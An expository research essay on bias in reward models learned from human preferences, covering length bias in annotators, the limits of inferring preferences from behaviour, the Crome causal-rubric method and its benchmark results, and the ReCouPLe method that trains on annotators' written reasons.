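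The quality of an edit also depends on whether it adds or removes a feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports scores from 1 to 10 that a language model gave to rewrites. When the researchers only asked for a rewrite, edits that added a feature scored 9.38 and edits that removed one scored 7.97. A procedure that first located the evidence for the feature in the text raised these scores to 9.60 and 9.32. A second language model gave similar scores, but the comparison included no human judges.

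### A cause of the choice may not be what annotators were meant to judge

Suppose the experiment is clean and supports Account C, so that length is a cause of the annotators' choices. If the developer asked which response the annotators would rather read, the annotators have answered that question, but if the developer asked which response was more correct, they have partly answered a different one. The longer response wins 79.9% of the edited pairs in both cases.

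Account B leaves a similar doubt. It says that length causes quality and that annotators judge quality accurately. But long answers might merely impress annotators, who then mistake this impression for quality. Replacing "quality" with "impression" throughout Account B changes none of its probabilities, for edited or unedited pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, that behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour.

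The result applies to an annotator whose choices follow the formula of Account C under every possible edit. This annotator might want both correctness and length, with weights of 1.10 and 1.73, and choose without bias. They would make the same choices if they wanted only correctness and had a bias of 1.73 towards length, or if they disliked length, with a weight of −1, and had a bias of 2.73 towards it. Ferrara and colleagues found the same problem with votes, which do not reveal a bias that all annotators share.

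Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking the simplest explanation of a person's behavior fails, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. They also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the reverse and errs systematically. This part of their argument is less rigorous than the theorem, since an explanation's complexity depends on the programming language used to express it, and there is no agreed standard for a reasonable language. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

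### Whether considered choices can define the target

A defender of the annotators may argue that, on many prompts, helpfulness may be nothing more than what people prefer after reading both answers carefully. If they still pick the longer answer, they want longer answers, and a developer who removes length from the score is imposing a different taste. This argument only needs to defend careful choices, not hasty ones.

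It has some force for brainstorming or advice, where no answer key exists. But it assumes that people made the choices in real datasets carefully, and several findings cast doubt on that. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the choices, the next page showed the rejected response as if the participant had picked it and asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

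This experiment shows that people are not firmly committed to such choices, but it does not show that the choices were arbitrary. The page displayed only one response, so participants had to rely on memory, and nobody asked them to choose again. Some of their justifications still drew on the response they had originally picked. However, Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

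Careless choices can also increase a reward model's reliance on length. When Wu swapped 30% of the training labels at random, the correlation between a reward model's score and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29, but the model still correctly predicted more than 61% of held-out choices.

Judges' knowledge also affects which answers they prefer. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared crowd workers, experts and language models as judges of answers with deliberate errors. All of them leaned towards longer texts, the experts least and GPT-4 most. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, GPT-4 rated answers with several minor factual errors at 1,206 and correct but short answers at 1,096, which means the answers with errors would win about 65% of comparisons between the two. Crowd workers gave similar ratings to answers with and without errors, apparently because they did little fact-checking.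 *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that confident wording may also make people more likely to believe a claim, so their judgements may be biased even when they are asked only about errors.

The experts' weaker bias supports the reply, because it suggests that some of the preference for longer responses disappears when annotators can check the content. But it also means that "considered" needs a definition that specifies how long annotators have, whether they check facts and how much they know about the subject.

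Careful annotators can also judge the wrong thing. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the questions will not expose the problem. The paper reports that in two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But this check only removes noise, and cannot show that the remaining annotators share the developer's idea of harm.

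The reply therefore works best when the developer wants to know what a particular group likes under particular conditions. It fails for arithmetic, where a wrong answer stays wrong however carefully annotators consider it.

### Crome and its rubrics

Researchers can also use edits to specify what should count. In the experiment on Accounts A, B and C, annotators choose between edited responses, and the editor learns what influences their choices. For Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) decide in advance which edited response is better and train the reward model to score it higher.

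Their causal model divides the properties of an answer into causal attributes, such as factuality, and spurious ones, such as formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, and that this relationship would stay the same if other people labeled the data or another model wrote the answers. The relationship between the reward and the spurious attributes may change. By this test, length would look causal if every group of annotators preferred longer answers.

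Crome adds two kinds of pair to the original preference data:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, reads the question and two answers and names five attributes that matter for rating them. It then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute, or the chosen answer to worsen one. The improved or undamaged version counts as the winner.
- Two answers to one question appear under an unrelated question, and the pair counts as a tie, because neither answer is relevant.

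For a tie, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the Bradley–Terry function that turns a difference into a probability. The loss is smallest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Crome keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, which leaves about 3.5 times as many training pairs as the original dataset had.

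### What the theory covers

The theorem treats every attribute as a yes-or-no property and the true reward as a weighted sum of a few causal attributes and pairs of them. It assumes that each edit flips one causal attribute perfectly and that no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one, so the edit leaves the spurious attributes unchanged. If length is spurious, for example, an edited answer has the same length as the original. A weight on length therefore cannot help explain the difference in reward, and choosing the smallest weights that fit the data sets it to zero. Weights on combinations, such as correctness together with length, can still help, so the proof has to bound them separately.

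The resulting bound on the error in the learned weights is

$$\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_2 \le 4\sqrt{2}\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1\left(\frac{4}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

Here θ contains the true weights and θ̂ the learned ones, k is the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of spurious ones and m the number of edited pairs. The vector θ_rest contains all the true weights except the largest few. The number of spurious attributes matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, raising ℓ from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of pairs needed to keep the last term the same.

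The theorem explains why edits can help, but its constants are too large to give a useful guarantee for Crome. The proof can set aside fewer than k/80 of the largest weights, so it sets aside none when k is 5, the number Crome uses. Even with unlimited edited pairs, the bound then allows an error of 4.5 times the combined size of all the true weights, which is worse than guessing that every weight is zero.

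The assumption about spurious attributes is also doubtful. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a causal attribute can also change spurious ones. In Account A, for example, the better answers become longer.

The unrelated questions are meant to deal with attributes that change along with an edit. If a correct answer is longer than its damaged version, labelling the two a tie under an unrelated question teaches the reward model not to reward length alone. But a reward model could satisfy every tie and still reward length in relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues describe a version of this outcome, in which bullet points are rewarded only if the content fits the question. The ties therefore do not force the model to ignore length or bullet points in relevant answers, and only experiments can show whether it does.

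### What Crome achieved

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds off-topic answers to the training data. RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer on chat, safety and reasoning prompts. reWordBench repeats the test after changes that should not affect the meaning, such as paraphrases, typing errors and added comments in code. The researchers reconstructed reWordBench because its creators had not released it.

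The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. A pairwise model reads both responses together, and a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
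| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome is slightly worse on held-out pairs from its own training distribution and clearly better elsewhere. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have rejected it. The invented pairs show why this can happen. A reward model that uses both features predicts 85% of the unedited choices, and one that uses only correctness predicts 75%. Ignoring length loses ten percentage points under all three accounts, even under Account A, where ignoring it is right. On the edited pairs under Account A, the model that uses only correctness is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the other.

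The largest gains were on safety prompts, where the pairwise model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with RRM to 87.1% with Crome. On the hardest chat prompts, the Bradley–Terry version of Crome scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%.

The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses. With 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9% of the time, and otherwise called a tie. GPT-4 was the judge with the strongest length bias in *Style Over Substance*, so this comparison deserves less weight than the others. On harmful prompts, every reward model picked unsafe responses more often as the number of responses grew from 2 to 32, but the increase was smaller for Crome (from 32.2% to 39.4%) than for the ordinary model (from 32.8% to 42.1%).

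Every version of Crome with ties did better than a version without them, which suggests that the edits alone leave spurious differences behind. The results also depend on which language model proposes the attributes and writes the edits. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the pairwise model's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench.

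### Whose intention the rubric states

Srivastava and colleagues stress that Crome doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it does need a list of causal ones, which a language model supplies. In their worked example, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, and the language model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the causal features. The paper's introduction gives length and formatting as typical spurious attributes, yet the rubric in this example rewards a good table and penalises unnecessary words.

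Both choices are reasonable, because the user asked for a table and few people like padding. But they are based on the language model's standard for a good answer. Its prompt contains the question and two sample answers, but doesn't state what the developer wants or what the annotators were asked to judge. If the language model favors detailed answers, "completeness" may bring length back into the score.

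The edits in the same example also change more than their targets. To improve the accuracy of the rejected answer, the language model added explanations of how each cause warms the planet. The new version is about 30 words longer and more complete, and it no longer contains a stray reference to a "Table 1". The edit still passed the language model's own check, as did eight of the other nine edits. The training label attributes the whole difference to accuracy, so a reward model could learn from this pair to prefer longer answers.

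Adding pairs of this kind also produces a compromise between the rubric and the annotators. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 ties to the invented preference data, each between two equally correct responses of different length, and fits one weight for correctness and one for length. The weight on length falls from 1.73 to 0.63 and the weight on correctness from 1.10 to 0.96. The model now gives a correct short answer a 58% chance of beating a wrong long one, up from 34.6%. More ties would push the weight on length closer to zero.

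The result is the same whether the ties correct a mistake about what influences annotators (Account A) or overrule the annotators (Account C). The developer may be entitled to do either, but one cannot tell from the training procedure which has happened.

A developer could write the rubric instead of leaving it to a language model. This makes the intention the developer's own, but Bell and Wang note that developers usually start with only a loose idea of the function they want, and that defining it precisely is practically impossible. One line may be enough for an arithmetic rubric, but a rubric for advice on a family quarrel could leave out things the developer would notice only in a bad answer.

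### Written reasons

Annotators can also say what mattered to them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* presents ReCouPLe, a method that trains a reward model on choices with short reasons attached. The researchers tested it on simulated robots, where an annotator compares two recorded movements instead of two texts. In one example, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two boxes, but the larger box is always red in training. The choice alone doesn't show whether the annotator cares about size or colour, but the reason "it picks up the large box" shows that it is size.

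ReCouPLe represents each movement as a list of numbers, φ. A language model that training does not change turns the task description into another list, θ, and the reason into a third, ψ. The reward is the product φ · θ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

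For example, suppose ψ = (1, 0), θ = (0.8, 0.6), and the preferred movement has φ = (2, 1) while the rejected one has φ = (1, 3). Along the reason, the preferred movement scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the rejected one scores 0.8. At right angles to it, they score 0.6 and 1.8. The rejected movement therefore has the higher total, 2.6 to 2.2.

Training then makes the score along the reason account for the choice. One version, ReCouPLe-EC, also penalises any difference between the two movements' scores at right angles to the reason. In the example, this penalty is (0.6 − 1.8)² = 1.44. A more lenient version, ReCouPLe-IC, only requires the difference along the reason to be larger than the difference at right angles to it. A further penalty stops the model from putting the entire reward in the direction of the reason.

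In the main test, the larger cube had a fixed colour for each task during training, and the researchers swapped the colours afterwards. They trained on two tasks with 1,000 pairs each and then gave reasons for only some of the pairs. The table shows how often ReCouPLe-EC preferred the correct movement after the swap. The first row shows a comparable model that received no reasons.

| Pairs with a reason | Pick up the larger cube | Place the larger cube |
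|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| 25% | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 76.7% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 82.0% | 94.0% |

A quarter of the reasons, 250, gave most of the benefit. But every pair had the same reason, that the cube was larger, so the test does not show how many reasons a dataset needs when annotators care about different things on different prompts. Wording the reason in 16 different ways did no harm, and raised accuracy on the picking task from 82.0% to 86.7%.

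Adding more pairs also helped when the pairs included reasons. On the picking task, ReCouPLe-EC improved from 73.3% with 200 pairs per task to 91.3% with 2,000. It did not always outperform the model without reasons. In a test with four tasks, it scored 86.0% at pulling the larger cube, compared with 90.7% for the model without reasons.

Gains were smaller in a test with several different reasons. The researchers trained on three tasks and tested on a fourth, and accuracy rose from 54.7% without reasons to 66.3% with ReCouPLe-EC. When they instead tied the background colour to the preferred movement and then swapped the colour, ReCouPLe-IC reached 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% for the model without reasons.

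In all these tests, the reasons came from the researchers' program, which had access to the true reward. In the test with several reasons, it picked each one with a probability that depended on how much that component had contributed to the preference. It could name a minor factor, but unlike people, it never invented one. Some participants in Wu's experiment justified the swapped response by citing its content, and one praised an answer as "specific and accurate" although it claimed that Lucifer was a planet. Wu also cites a study in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

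An invented reason can still identify the intended construct. Suppose Account C is true and every annotator writes "it is more correct" because the instructions asked for the more correct response. The reasons correctly name what the developer wanted annotators to judge, but the annotators actually chose by length. In 2,500 of the 10,000 pairs they chose the less correct response, so a quarter of the reasons are false, and ReCouPLe would train its measure of correctness on the false reasons along with the true ones.

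### What each source costs and what it settles

| Source of information | What somebody must supply | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices between edited responses | A suspected feature, careful edits and new choices, perhaps 20 for a large effect | Whether the feature moves annotators | Whether it should |
| Edited pairs with labels from a rubric | A list of qualities for each prompt and, in Crome, about ten new pairs for each original one before filtering | Which qualities the score should reward, according to whoever wrote the rubric | Whether annotators or the developer agree |
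| Written reasons | A sentence with some of the choices | Which of several coinciding features an annotator names | Whether that feature caused the choice |
| A stated intention | A decision about each feature that comes under suspicion | Whether the score should depend on the feature | What annotators actually responded to |

Stating an intention takes little effort if it is a single requirement, such as Fein and colleagues' rule that verbosity should make no difference when correctness is fixed. Applying a detailed rubric takes more work. In *JudgmentBench*, annotators of legal work took a median of 4.73 minutes to score with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces. Their comparisons also agreed far better with the quality order that the researchers had built into the work, with a rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores.

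This result favours collecting judgments through comparisons, but it does not remove the need for a stated intention. The researchers could measure the annotators' success only because they had already decided which pieces were better.
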